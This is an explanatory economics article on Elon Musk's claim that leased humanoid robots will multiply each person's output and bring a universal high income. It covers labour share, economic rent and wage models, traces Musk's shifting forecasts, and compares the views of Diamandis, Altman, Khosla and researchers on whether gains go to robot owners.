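# Personal robots, productivity per person and universal high income

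## The claim and the economic terms it uses

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, claims that cheap general-purpose robots will let one person do the work of many, and that output will then grow until everyone can have a high income. On *The Tim Pool Show*, an online talk show, he said in December 2026 that a contractor could manage a team of 20 robots and "your income is like 20 times ..." He said an Uber driver could likewise run 20 self-driving cars around the clock. When Pool asked where the average person would get the money to buy from such businesses, Musk instead explained how people would get the robots, saying "You just rent them." He said nobody would need capital to start as long as revenue exceeded the lease cost. In *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, the journalist Gioino (2026) observed that Musk did not say what happens to the drivers and contractors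 who lose their work to robots.

This claim combines several claims, so economists ask several questions about it. The first is an engineering and management question about how much 20 robots can produce under one person's direction. The second is a market question about what customers will pay for that output once many other people have robots too. The third is what happens to people who direct no robots, because a contractor's earnings, however large, are not a universal income.

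### What a personal robot is

A personal robot is a general-purpose robot, often humanoid, that one person or household owns or rents to do physical work. One example is NEO, a humanoid from the California company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, describes a 66-pound robot that folds laundry, organises shelves and tidies rooms. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. When it does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through. A cheaper rival, Isaac 1 from Weave Robotics, sorts laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms for $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026).

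Industrial robots already do a great deal of the world's work, but they differ from personal robots. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes of movement, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. Factories had 5 million of them in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body. Traditional arms operate in a separate workspace. The newer "collaborative" models, which the federation describes in *Industrial Robots*, share a space with people, but engineers still arrange that space for the job. A home robot has to cope with whatever is on the floor and with an owner who has no training. The federation's *World Robotics* (2025) distinguishes consumer robots as those a layperson can set up and run safely.

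The line between personal and business use is unclear. The International Organization for Standardization distinguishes personal from professional service robots but defines neither, and it lists cleaning, cooking and handling items as examples of both. Musk's claim depends on that overlap. A robot that folds its owner's towels is a household appliance, but it becomes business equipment when it folds a customer's towels for money. The International Federation of Robotics would leave his fleet of 20 taxis out of its robot statistics, because it counts self-driving passenger vehicles as part of the car industry.

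Software differs from both kinds of machine. A company can copy a program almost for free, but the program can only do work with information. A robot can scrub a bath, but each additional robot needs its own motors and batteries, wears out, and can be in only one house at a time. Musk made the same distinction on Pool's show, where he said that his chatbot Grok already lets one person start a company and that robots will extend this to physical work.

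### One cleaner and one robot

Suppose a cleaner works alone for 160 hours a month and makes 40 visits at $200 each, which is within the average range of $170 to $220 that Fortune (2025) reported for a human housekeeper. Before supplies and travel, she earns $8,000 a month. She then leases a robot for $500 a month, roughly the price of NEO, and she and the robot make 60 visits in the same 160 hours. The 20 extra visits are an assumption, not a measured result.

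**Labour productivity** is output per hour of human work, or per worker. The cleaner's productivity rises by half, from one visit every four hours to one every two hours and forty minutes. The robot's hours are not counted, so a machine that adds output without adding human hours raises labour productivity, whoever gets the money. Official statistics use the same ratio for whole economies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

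**Capital** means productive assets such as machines, buildings, software and robots. When Musk says that a person who leases robots needs no capital, he means that she needs no savings. Somebody still owns the robot and collects the fee. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* explains that NEO's monthly fee doesn't go toward buying the robot, and the customer pays until she returns it. After about 40 months she will have paid as much as the robot's purchase price and still won't own it. With Isaac 1, this takes 18 months.

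The **marginal product** of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. The cleaner's first robot adds 20 visits a month, worth $4,000 at her present price. A second would probably add fewer, since she still has to drive between houses and check the work. In competitive markets, an input's marginal product determines what it earns. If a robot brings in $4,000 and costs $500 to lease, other cleaners will lease one too, until the lease price rises, the price of a visit falls, or both. Customers may also lease the robot themselves and dismiss the cleaner, since Fortune calculated that weekly visits at the upper rate add up to NEO's $20,000 price in under two years.

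"Rent" has two senses here, and confusing them weakens the argument. The robot's **rental price** is the $500 fee for a month's use. **Economic rent** is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, and it usually comes from scarcity or market power. If $400 a month covers the cost of building, financing and repairing the robot, then $100 of the fee is economic rent. If only one company makes a robot that can clean a house, it can charge almost $4,000 and the cleaner will still accept, because she is no worse off than before. Nearly all of that fee would be economic rent. The cleaner could collect some economic rent herself if her labor were scarce, for example if she were the only cleaner with a permit to work in a large apartment block.

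**Labour share** is the part of income that goes to workers as pay. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives it for a sector as labour compensation divided by output in current dollars. If the lease is $500, the cleaner keeps $11,500 of the $12,000 she takes in, a labour share of 96 percent. If the lease is $4,000, she keeps $8,000, or 67 percent, and her income is unchanged even though her productivity has risen by half.

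The US labour share has been falling for decades, though not because of home robots. It reached 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, the Gulf Daily News reported. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, says the gains from rising productivity are going increasingly to business owners and investors. The causes of the decline include weaker unions and globalisation, so it is poor evidence about what robots in particular will do.

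**Nominal income** is an amount of money, and **real income** is what that money buys. If the cleaner's pay rises from $8,000 to $11,500 while every price rises by 44 percent, she has gained nothing. Real income can also rise while nominal income falls. Suppose competition between cleaners with robots pushes the price of a visit down to $140. Her 60 visits now bring in $8,400, and after the $500 lease she ends the month with $7,900, slightly less than before the robot. Her customers have gained, but she is better off only if the things she buys have become cheaper as well. Real pay can also fall across a whole economy while productivity rises. Quartz (2026) reported that real hourly compensation in the United States fell by 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, although output per hour was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier. A single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

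### Output per person, income per person and the income of the poorest

Much of the disagreement about robots comes from confusing three quantities. Output per person is total production divided by the population. Income per person is the total income of residents divided by the population. The income of the poorest person is what that person has to live on, and an average doesn't show it.

In an economy of ten people, suppose each person makes and consumes one basket of goods a month. If robots raise total output from 10 baskets a month to 100, output per person rises tenfold, but how much each person can consume depends on who owns the robots and what the others can still earn.

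| What happens in the ten-person economy | Output per person | Income per person | Income of the poorest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten people own the robots equally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One resident owns the robots; the other nine earn what they did before | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| A company abroad owns the robots and takes all the extra output | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One resident owns the robots; the other nine lose their work | 10 | 10 | 0 |

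When one resident owns the robots and the other nine earn what they did before, the owner receives 91 baskets and the nine receive one each. Average income still rises tenfold. Foreign ownership of the robots also makes residents' income lower than the country's output, because the goods are made locally but the proceeds go abroad.

Renting does not by itself change this. Suppose each of the nine leases robots from the owner, as Musk proposes, and now makes ten baskets a month. If the owner can charge the full value of what the robots add, each tenant pays nine baskets in rent and keeps one. The owner again has 91 baskets, and the nine tenants are exactly as well off as before, although every worker in the economy is ten times as productive. If several owners compete for tenants, the rent falls towards the cost of providing a robot and the tenants keep more. The tenants' gains therefore depend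 heavily on how scarce robots are and how many firms supply them.

### Universal basic income and universal high income

A universal payment adds directly to the income of the poorest person. *About basic income*, from BIEN, the international network of basic income researchers and advocates, defines basic income as a periodic cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. The definition does not set an amount. It excludes one-off grants, payments to households, and food or vouchers. It would also exclude a free robot for every home, and the "Universal Basic Compute" that Semafor attributes to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, if people received it as computing power and not as money.

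Universal high income (UHI) is Musk's phrase for a universal income far above basic needs. He told the UK's AI safety summit in 2023 that people would have this instead of a universal basic income (UBI), but Gioino notes that Musk did not explain the difference. By December 2026 he preferred the phrase "universal epic income", meaning enough for anyone to travel to the Moon or Mars, and he expected it within five to ten years.

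The philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist, who has argued for basic income for decades, thinks universal high income (UHI) does not differ in kind from universal basic income (UBI). In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he says the two are different if "basic" means just enough to cover basic needs, but if it means the base under a person's other income, then "a UHI is really just a good UBI." People can earn more and pay tax on those earnings without losing the payment, so however high it is, those who live on it alone have the lowest income in the country.

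Widerquist is right about the name, and his reasoning also shows what a universal high income would have to achieve. In the earlier example of a ten-person economy, one resident owns the robots and the other nine have lost their work. If the government taxes the owner 40 baskets and pays four to everyone, including the owner, the nine each have four times what they had before the robots, and the owner still has 64 baskets. If the government pays only half a basket each, the scheme is just as universal and unconditional, but the nine are worse off than when they worked. The payment cannot exceed ten baskets, because that is all the economy produces per person. Output per person therefore limits how high a universal income can be, and the tax and ownership rules determine how close the payment comes to that limit.

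Musk's statements mix three routes to a high income. The contractor with 20 robots earns it from customers. In an April 2026 post, Musk instead called for cheques from the federal government as the answer to unemployment caused by AI. Semafor's summary of the idea adds falling costs, which would let everyone afford a good life on whatever money they have. Only the cheques are designed to reach everyone, since the other routes require robots to direct or some money to spend.

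Musk and like-minded technologists expect robots to make goods so plentiful that everyone will have a high income. Many economists accept that output may soar but expect most of the gains to go to whoever owns the robots. Others think human work will stay valuable, because some tasks will be hard to automate or because people will still want other people to do them. The three groups disagree about how many robots one person can direct and what that work would pay, how fast robots and output can grow, who will own the machines, whether governments will share out the proceeds, and whether money will still matter if they do.

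## The case that robots will bring a high income to everyone

Musk made this case most fully in three conversations in early 2026. In January he spoke to Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE technology competitions and host of the podcast *Moonshots*, and The Singju Post (2026) published the transcript. Later that month he spoke to Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February he spoke to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the conversation as *Elon Musk*.

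The argument is that total output equals the number of robots multiplied by what each one produces. Robots can help build more robots, so their number doesn't depend on how many people there are, and each person can direct or lease several. Goods and services would then become plentiful and cheap, and either the government would pay everyone or prices would fall so far that income would hardly matter. Musk gives reasons for the claims about production, but he mostly guesses at how the goods would reach everybody, and he sometimes admits it.

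Elon Musk has a lot to gain if people believe him. Fortune reported in November 2025 that he wants Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to make up 80 percent of the company's value. SpaceX's share sale in June 2026 took his net worth past $1.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

### Output as robots times productivity

At Davos, Fink asked whether the economic expansion Musk expected would be broad or narrow. Musk began by saying that output is "the average productivity per robot times the number of robots." In symbols, Y = N × p, where N is the number of robots and p is the average amount each one produces in a year. This is true by definition, just as today's output is the number of workers times output per worker. Musk's point is that the number of workers changes slowly, while factories can keep making robots.

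Suppose a country has 100 million workers who each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 trillion altogether. If it adds a billion robots, each half as productive as a worker, they produce another $50 trillion. Output per person rises sixfold without anyone working an extra hour. So robots could make a country much richer even if they were worse than people at most jobs. But this example assumes, as Musk does, that the billionth robot adds as much as the first. The cleaner's second robot would probably have added less than her first, and keeping a billion robots busy would take a great deal of ore, electricity and floor to clean.

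Musk expects output per robot to rise too. He told both Diamandis and Patel that a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of its software, its chips and its dexterity, and that all three are improving exponentially. If each doubled in a year, the robot would become eight times as useful. Musk gave no measurements to support this formula. A robot with a clumsy hand may gain very little from a better chip, and Musk told Patel that the hand is harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined.

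Musk's best argument about productivity concerns skill. Surgeons are scarce because each one takes many years to train, has limited hours and makes mistakes. Once one robot can operate well, a company can copy its skill to all the others, which is impossible with human surgeons. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes a robot that can already do the job. Diamandis added that patients ask surgeons how many times they have done an operation, and that robots with a shared memory could draw on every operation any of them had performed. Musk predicted in January 2026 that Optimus would outperform the best surgeons within three years, and that everyone would then have better medical care than the US president has now.

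For the same reason, he thinks abundance requires robots to do all the necessary work. "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all," he told Fink. If a task still needs people and only some people can do it, whatever depends on that task stays scarce, and some people have to go without it.

### Robots that build robots

Musk thinks America's main weakness against China is its smaller workforce, since China has about four times as many people. He told Patel and Collison that the United States needs far more ore refineries but "you just run out of humans" to staff them. He wants robots to do that work, including refining the ore used to build more robots.

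Musk calls Optimus "the infinite money glitch", after the video-game bugs that give players unlimited money. If each robot, with its share of the factory and materials, could make one more robot a year, the number of robots would double every year, from a million to just over a billion in ten years, which is faster than any human population grows. In a March 2026 interview summarised in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis (2026), Musk forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, or about 26 percent a year.

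Collison objected that labour is only one input to production, and that land or copper might run short. Musk conceded, "Infinity is big. So no, not infinite." He still thought the economy could grow by many orders of magnitude, perhaps a millionfold, because people use so little of the sun's energy. That answers the worry about energy in the very long run, but it doesn't show that copper mines or power lines could expand quickly enough over the next decade. At Davos, Musk said electricity was the limiting factor for AI, with supply outside China growing by at most 4 percent a year. When Diamandis's co-host, the investor Dave Blundin, asked what would constrain the number of robots, Diamandis suggested metal and Musk said that manufacturing is very difficult.

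Patel raised another difficulty, that building a million robots seems to require the manufacturing capacity the robots are supposed to provide. Musk replied that a small number of robots could start building more robots "pretty quickly", but gave no figures. Optimus needs custom motors, gears and electronics that have no existing supply chain, and Musk said output of such a product starts "agonizingly slow". In January he confirmed that Optimus robots were not yet building other Optimus robots. Gioino reported that Tesla began early production that October and aims to make about 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, which would be roughly a million a year.

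So Musk does argue that robots could multiply. The speed, on which all his dates depend, is closer to an assertion.

### How the output would reach everyone

Fink asked how to spread the gains widely. Musk said this would happen naturally, because AI companies want as many customers as possible, the cost of AI is falling every year, and free "open" models trail the best private ones by perhaps a year. He also predicted that everyone on Earth would have a humanoid robot to look after children or elderly parents.

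Competition of this kind spreads cheap products widely. But Musk's evidence comes from software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and he extends it to machines that somebody has to build one at a time. He also assumes that robot makers will compete as hard as AI companies do. And people can buy cheap AI without getting any income from it.

Musk's answer on income, as he told Tim Pool, is that people can lease their robots. Leasing would deal with one obstacle, the lack of savings, but competitors could lease robots too and take away much of the gain, as with the cleaner. Musk gave no argument for the contractor's twentyfold income.

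The leasing step is also hard to reconcile with what Musk told Patel in February. He predicted that companies made up purely of AI and robots would "vastly outperform" any that had people in the loop, and that raising the productivity of human companies was "simply a short-term thing". He compared this to a spreadsheet, which would get worse if a person had to calculate even a few of its cells. A contractor directing 20 robots is a person in the loop, so if Musk is right, customers will soon prefer the robots without the contractor.

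The two statements are consistent only if directing robots is a temporary stage. Musk described an early version of that stage at Tesla. He guessed that the current Optimus could do 10 to 20 percent of the work people do in one of Tesla's large factories, and he expected the company to employ more people while making far more cars and robots per employee. For the period after that, his case rests on falling prices and government payments.

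Diamandis argued that when robots do the work, labour will cost only as much as the machines and their electricity, and AI will supply intelligence for almost nothing. The price of a product will then come mainly from materials and energy. He suggested that "universal high income" should perhaps be called "universal high stuff" and services, and Musk agreed. Musk's "best guess" was that prices would drop because output would grow faster than the supply of money.

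The argument assumes that competition forces sellers to pass on lower costs and that people have money to buy the products. Diamandis raised the second point with Musk, saying that buyers would still need money if labour costs disappeared and profits rose sharply, and asked whether the government would tax the profits and hand them out. Musk, who had told him a little earlier that "it's not like I got this all figured out," replied that nobody needs to save for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter. He didn't answer the question about buyers.

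Later in the conversation, Musk said that governments move too slowly to manage AI but can send people money, as the United States did during the Covid pandemic. His April 2026 post proposing federal cheques drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). He added that the cheques would not cause inflation because robots would produce so much. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) called the proposal mistaken but accepted that AI would push prices down. Musk did not say how large the cheques would be or name a tax to fund them.

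Musk also argues that there is no alternative. In November 2025 he called AI and robots "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the US debt crisis. Fortune (2025) reported that the government's interest bill had reached $1.22 trillion for the 2025 fiscal year. A year later he warned that only "superintelligence robots" could prevent a "total societal collapse" (Welch, 2026). If he is right about the debt, that is a strong reason to want robots to succeed, but it is no reason to think they will, or that a heavily indebted government would spend the proceeds on cheques.

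Tesla has made this future its corporate aim. The theme of its Master Plan Part IV, a strategy statement published in September 2025, is "sustainable abundance." In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk told the investor Ron Baron that the phrase means abundance for all that does not destroy the natural world. Baron asked how people would decide who gets what, and whether somebody who liked his house could move in. Musk said robots would build anyone a house, or a castle, "as long as you don't insist on it being in a particular location." Location is a large exception because it accounts for much of what people pay for in a house.

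### How Musk's forecast has changed

Musk began with the conventional idea of a universal basic income. In 2016 he told the broadcaster CNBC that automation would probably lead to one, adding "I'm not sure what else one would do" (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*). He repeated in 2018 that a universal income would become necessary if AI took most jobs. By the UK summit of 2023 he had replaced "basic" with "high". In *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) noted that he called the new version "a leveler, an equalizer" without describing how it would work. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that money would not matter by 2036, a forecast that Lichtenberg (2026) examined in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

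| Date | Forecast | By when | How people would get the income or goods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Universal basic income is likely | No date | A regular payment | Morris |
| November 2023 | Universal high income, and no job is needed | No date | Not explained | McGlauflin and Abrams |
| November 2025 | Work is optional | 2035 to 2045 | Millions of robots raise output; money eventually stops being relevant | Fortune |
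| January 2026, with Diamandis | Universal high income, with social unrest | Retirement savings stop mattering in 10 to 20 years | Falling prices, perhaps cheques | The Singju Post |
| January 2026, Davos | More robots than people | Robots on sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Everyone has a robot | World Economic Forum |
| April 2026 | Universal high income as the remedy for unemployment caused by AI | No date | Federal cheques | The Washington Times |
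| July 2026 | Money does not matter | 2036 | More goods than anyone can use | Lichtenberg |
| December 2026 | Universal epic income | 2031 to 2036 | Robot output in general; leased robots for those who want a business | Gioino |

These forecasts don't all predict the same thing, but in each one Musk promises more than he did in 2016, and the dates have moved closer. In November 2025, his earliest date for optional work was 2035. Thirteen months later, his earliest date for an income that would pay for a trip to Mars was 2031. Tesla had started making Optimus between those two forecasts, but only just.

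Musk has gone back and forth on how people would get the income. He first proposed a government payment and returned to that idea in April 2026, three months after agreeing with Diamandis that universal high income was "not about taxation and redistribution". In August he complained on X that ancient Rome had given out free bread, which Novak (2026) found hard to reconcile with promises of money for everyone. Musk could consistently reply that handouts harm a society only as long as it needs its people to work. But then people who lose their jobs before robots do everything might have to wait for the money.

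Musk has said little about those people. At the White House in September 2026, he promised that robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered, "Jobs have always changed." That did not address the objection, because many people in the United States get health insurance through an employer.

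### Diamandis, Altman and Khosla

Diamandis is more optimistic than Musk about the long run but more worried about the next few years. He sees history as a long improvement that most people overlook, and in the January interview he called it "insane" that 45 percent of Americans in a Pew survey would rather live in the past, while 14 percent would choose the future. He has a business interest in that outlook, since he promotes a newsletter on technology trends during the podcast and co-founded a health-screening company. But he told Musk he was concerned about "the next three to seven years", and he ended the discussion by urging Musk to think more about universal high income.

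Diamandis has since relayed a three-stage forecast from Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income. The Basic Income Earth Network reproduced his account. Yang expects a "brutal" period of one to three years in which people need a basic income as a bridge, then three to eight years of building universal basic services, and only then a universal high income. Unlike Musk's version, this provides for people who lose their work before goods become cheap. But it makes the high income depend on governments acting early, when there is least to share because output has hardly grown.

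Sam Altman argued for a universal basic income before Musk began calling for a universal high income. Semafor reported in April 2026 that Altman had recently expressed support for basic income or even for a share of computing power. A June headline in the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) presented such a share as a replacement for salaries. Altman has also proposed a public wealth fund, modeled on Alaska's oil dividend, that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens.

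In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, and that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to do the same. Gooya News (2026) added that he had first raised the idea in early 2025. He appears to still support cash payments alongside share ownership. He presumably prefers shares because they grow with the industry, while a fixed payment does not. The sum is small so far, though. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth a one-time amount of about $125 each.

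Unusually, Altman runs OpenAI but holds no equity in it, a choice he discussed with Vanity Fair, as Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. The company itself stands to benefit from the offer, which the Financial Times described as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington.

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and an early investor in OpenAI, accepts almost everything Musk says about the technology. When Musk forecast that money would not matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In his 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he argues that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor amplified human brainpower, whereas AI replaces it. AI could therefore take over most jobs in fields such as law and health care, and produce enough for everyone to live comfortably.

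Khosla thinks the same fact makes the distribution of income a danger. If employers no longer need people's labour, wages fall, and falling prices are little help to people with no wage. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned of an "economic dystopia" in which wealth collects at the top while intellectual and physical labour lose their value. He proposes a universal basic income but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one. At a Stanford event, he said he expects about five years of rising productivity and cost-cutting, followed by a decade of deflation.

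Khosla and Musk agree that robots and AI could produce enough for everyone, but they disagree about how the gains would spread. Musk told Fink that this would happen naturally because companies want customers. Khosla thinks that capitalism left to itself could create a "severe redistribution problem" that voters and legislators would have to solve.

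## The case that most of the gains will go to the owners of robots

Khosla's fear about wages follows from a simple economic argument. If a robot can do anything a worker can, an employer will pay the worker no more than a robot would cost for the same work, and whatever robots add to output will go mostly to their owners. How far wages fall, and whether they recover, depends mainly on what production needs besides work.

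### A model in which robots replace workers one for one

The simplest version has three inputs. L is the number of human workers, R is the number of robots, and K is all other capital, such as buildings, vehicles and power stations. Output is

Y = K^a × (L + bR)^(1−a)

where b is a robot's output relative to a worker's. A robot with b = 0.5 does half as much as a person, and L + bR is the total amount of work available. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of income that goes to the owners of other capital. Economists often set it at a third.

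The plus sign is the strong assumption, because it means that firms can swap robots for people in any job and choose between them only on cost.

The wage is again labour's marginal product, here the derivative of Y with respect to L:

w = (1−a) × (K / (L + bR))^a

So the wage depends on how much other capital there is for each unit of work. A robot with b = 1 lowers it exactly as much as one more job-seeker would. Multiplying the wage by L and dividing by Y gives labour's share of income:

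labour share = (1−a) × L / (L + bR)

K does not appear in that expression, so adding buildings and vehicles cannot raise labour's share, though it can raise the wage. Labour's share shrinks as the number of robots grows.

Take a = 1/3 and b = 1, start with one worker and one unit of other capital, and add the 20 robots of Musk's contractor.

| | No robots | 20 robots, other capital fixed | 20 robots, other capital up 21-fold | 20 robots, investors choose the mix |
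|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other capital | 1 | 1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Output | 1 | 7.6 | 21 | 16.7 |
| Wage | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Labour's share of income | 67% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Income of the owners of robots and other capital | 0.33 | 7.4 | 20.3 | 16.1 |

If other capital stays fixed, 21 units of work rely on the buildings and vehicles that used to serve one. Output rises 7.6-fold, the wage falls by about 64 percent, and labour's share of income drops from 67 percent to about 3 percent. The owners' income rises 22-fold.

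If other capital also grows 21-fold, each unit of work has as much of it as before. Output rises 21-fold, but the wage stays the same, so the worker is no better or worse off.

Even that is probably too hopeful, because investors would not choose it. Suppose a robot and a unit of other capital cost the same to build and wear out equally fast. When other capital has grown 21-fold, a robot earns 0.67 a year and a unit of other capital earns only 0.33, so investors put their money into robots. The returns are equal when there is half a unit of other capital for each unit of work. A robot, a unit of other capital and a worker then each earn 0.53. The worker's wage is 21 percent lower than before the robots, and it stays there however rich the economy becomes, because investors go on adding robots and other capital in the same proportion. Better robots lower the wage further, to 0.42 if b = 2.

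Free investment therefore ties the wage to the cost of a robot. If a robot rents for more than it costs to build, finance and maintain, investors build more of them until the rental price comes down. If a worker costs more than the robots that could replace her, firms lease the robots. The wage ends up equal to the rental price divided by b. If a humanoid costs $20,000, NEO's price, and lasts five years, it has to earn about $6,000 a year, plus power and repairs, to give investors a 10 percent return. If it could do everything a full-time employee does, no employer would pay an employee much more than that. If it could do half as much, the limit would be about $12,000. NEO is nowhere near this capable, but a cheap robot that was would limit pay in this way.

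Musk would reply that goods will get cheaper too. The model already includes this effect, because w is the quantity of goods a worker's pay will buy.

### Why more machines have meant higher wages until now

Machines have multiplied for two centuries and wages have risen with them, so the one-for-one model does not describe the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why. Philip Trammell is an economist at the research group Epoch AI, and Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Musk. They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

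They argue that Piketty underrated how much machines depend on human labor. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but having more hammers around makes each pair of hands more valuable. As owners accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and when one becomes more plentiful, its owners receive a larger share of income. If it is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and the owners' share shrinks. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less than when it was scarce. In the one-for-one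 model, the elasticity between robots and workers is infinite.

There is good evidence that capital and labour are complements today. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell added in a June 2026 interview with Patel that, in one sense, no industry has yet completely automated anything. If the people who made the machines and their parts are counted, capital's share in American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50 percent.

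But all this evidence concerns machines that need people at some stage, so it cannot show what would happen once machines no longer need them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Owners could then keep adding robots without running short of people to work with them, so each robot would stay useful and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent. People might still work, perhaps for high pay, but their pay would be a tiny part of total income.

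Trammell later wrote, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models assume that machines can do everything and will outnumber people. The main reason to doubt the result is that people might go on paying for work done by humans.

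Under partial automation, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a model in which automation always raises output per worker. The wage falls if AI is a perfect substitute for labour, but if AI complements labour, the wage rises more slowly than output, so income still shifts to capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages in America but continue to lower labour's share, which has been falling for decades. It warns that inequality would widen because so few people own much capital.

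Even the past decline in labour's share is disputed. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told Patel that accounting rules have changed over the past few decades, and that one study that held them constant found no decline. If he is right, the fall in the official figures is not an early sign of what Trammell and Patel predict.

### How long wages might take to recover

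The elasticity of substitution between robots and workers could lie anywhere between one and infinity. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines that range. Its model gives robots and traditional capital separate roles, as in the model above, and assumes that workers spend everything they earn while a small group of capitalists does all the saving.

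In the model by Berg and colleagues, robots compete with workers, which lowers wages immediately. Robots also make buildings and other equipment more profitable, so the owners build more, which slowly raises demand for workers. Wages fall at first if the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers exceeds a threshold, which equals the elasticity between other capital and work divided by other capital's share of income. Berg and colleagues set these two values at 0.5 and 0.35, so the threshold is about 1.4.

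In one simulation, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers was 2.5 and robots became three times as productive, with most of the improvement in the first 15 years. Real wages stayed below their starting level for 20 years, partly because investors moved money into robots and let other capital shrink by 4 percent in the first five years. In the long run, output rose by 71 percent and wages by 24 percent, while labour's share of income fell from 61 to 44 percent. Over the whole period, workers on balance lost the equivalent of about 1 percent of their initial consumption, while capitalists gained about 24 percent.

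When robots are closer substitutes for workers, wages eventually rise more, but the gains take much longer to arrive. In a variant where robots could do only some tasks, an elasticity of substitution of 10 kept wages below their starting level for 142 years. Faster investment made the wage slump shorter but deeper. With an elasticity of 2.5, the slump lasted 21 years instead of 27, but wages fell by 7.9 percent at the worst point instead of 5.3 percent.

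When robots were perfect substitutes for workers, wages never recovered. They ended 13.4 percent lower, while capitalists' income grew without limit. This is the same permanent loss as in the worked example when investors choose the mix. The worst outcome for any group came in a variant where robots competed with low-skilled workers but complemented skilled ones. Skilled wages rose by 56 to 157 percent in the long run, and low-skilled wages fell by 26 to 56 percent.

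The claim about "generations" depends on the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. Berg and colleagues knew of no econometric estimate of it, so they tried values from 2.5 to infinity. Their assumption that workers never save also makes workers worse off in the model, since a worker with some shares would receive part of the capitalists' gain. Neither doubt changes the order of events, in which pay falls first because new buildings and equipment take years to accumulate. Berg and colleagues also found that, in the run with the 20-year slump, transfers that peaked at only 2.7 percent of output would have protected workers' incomes and left capitalists better off.

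### Restrepo's argument that average wages would be higher

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about wages but a more pessimistic one about labour's share. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He studied an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. For physical work, he counted the energy machines use as well as the computing.

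He divided work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, for which he suggested crafts and hospitality as examples, doesn't. As computing power grows, it eventually pays to automate all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

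Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, more machines made people more productive. In this economy people and machines simply add to each other. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replace her, just as a worker in the one-for-one model earns what it costs to replace her with a robot. Supplementary work pays less than that limit, since otherwise firms would automate it as well.

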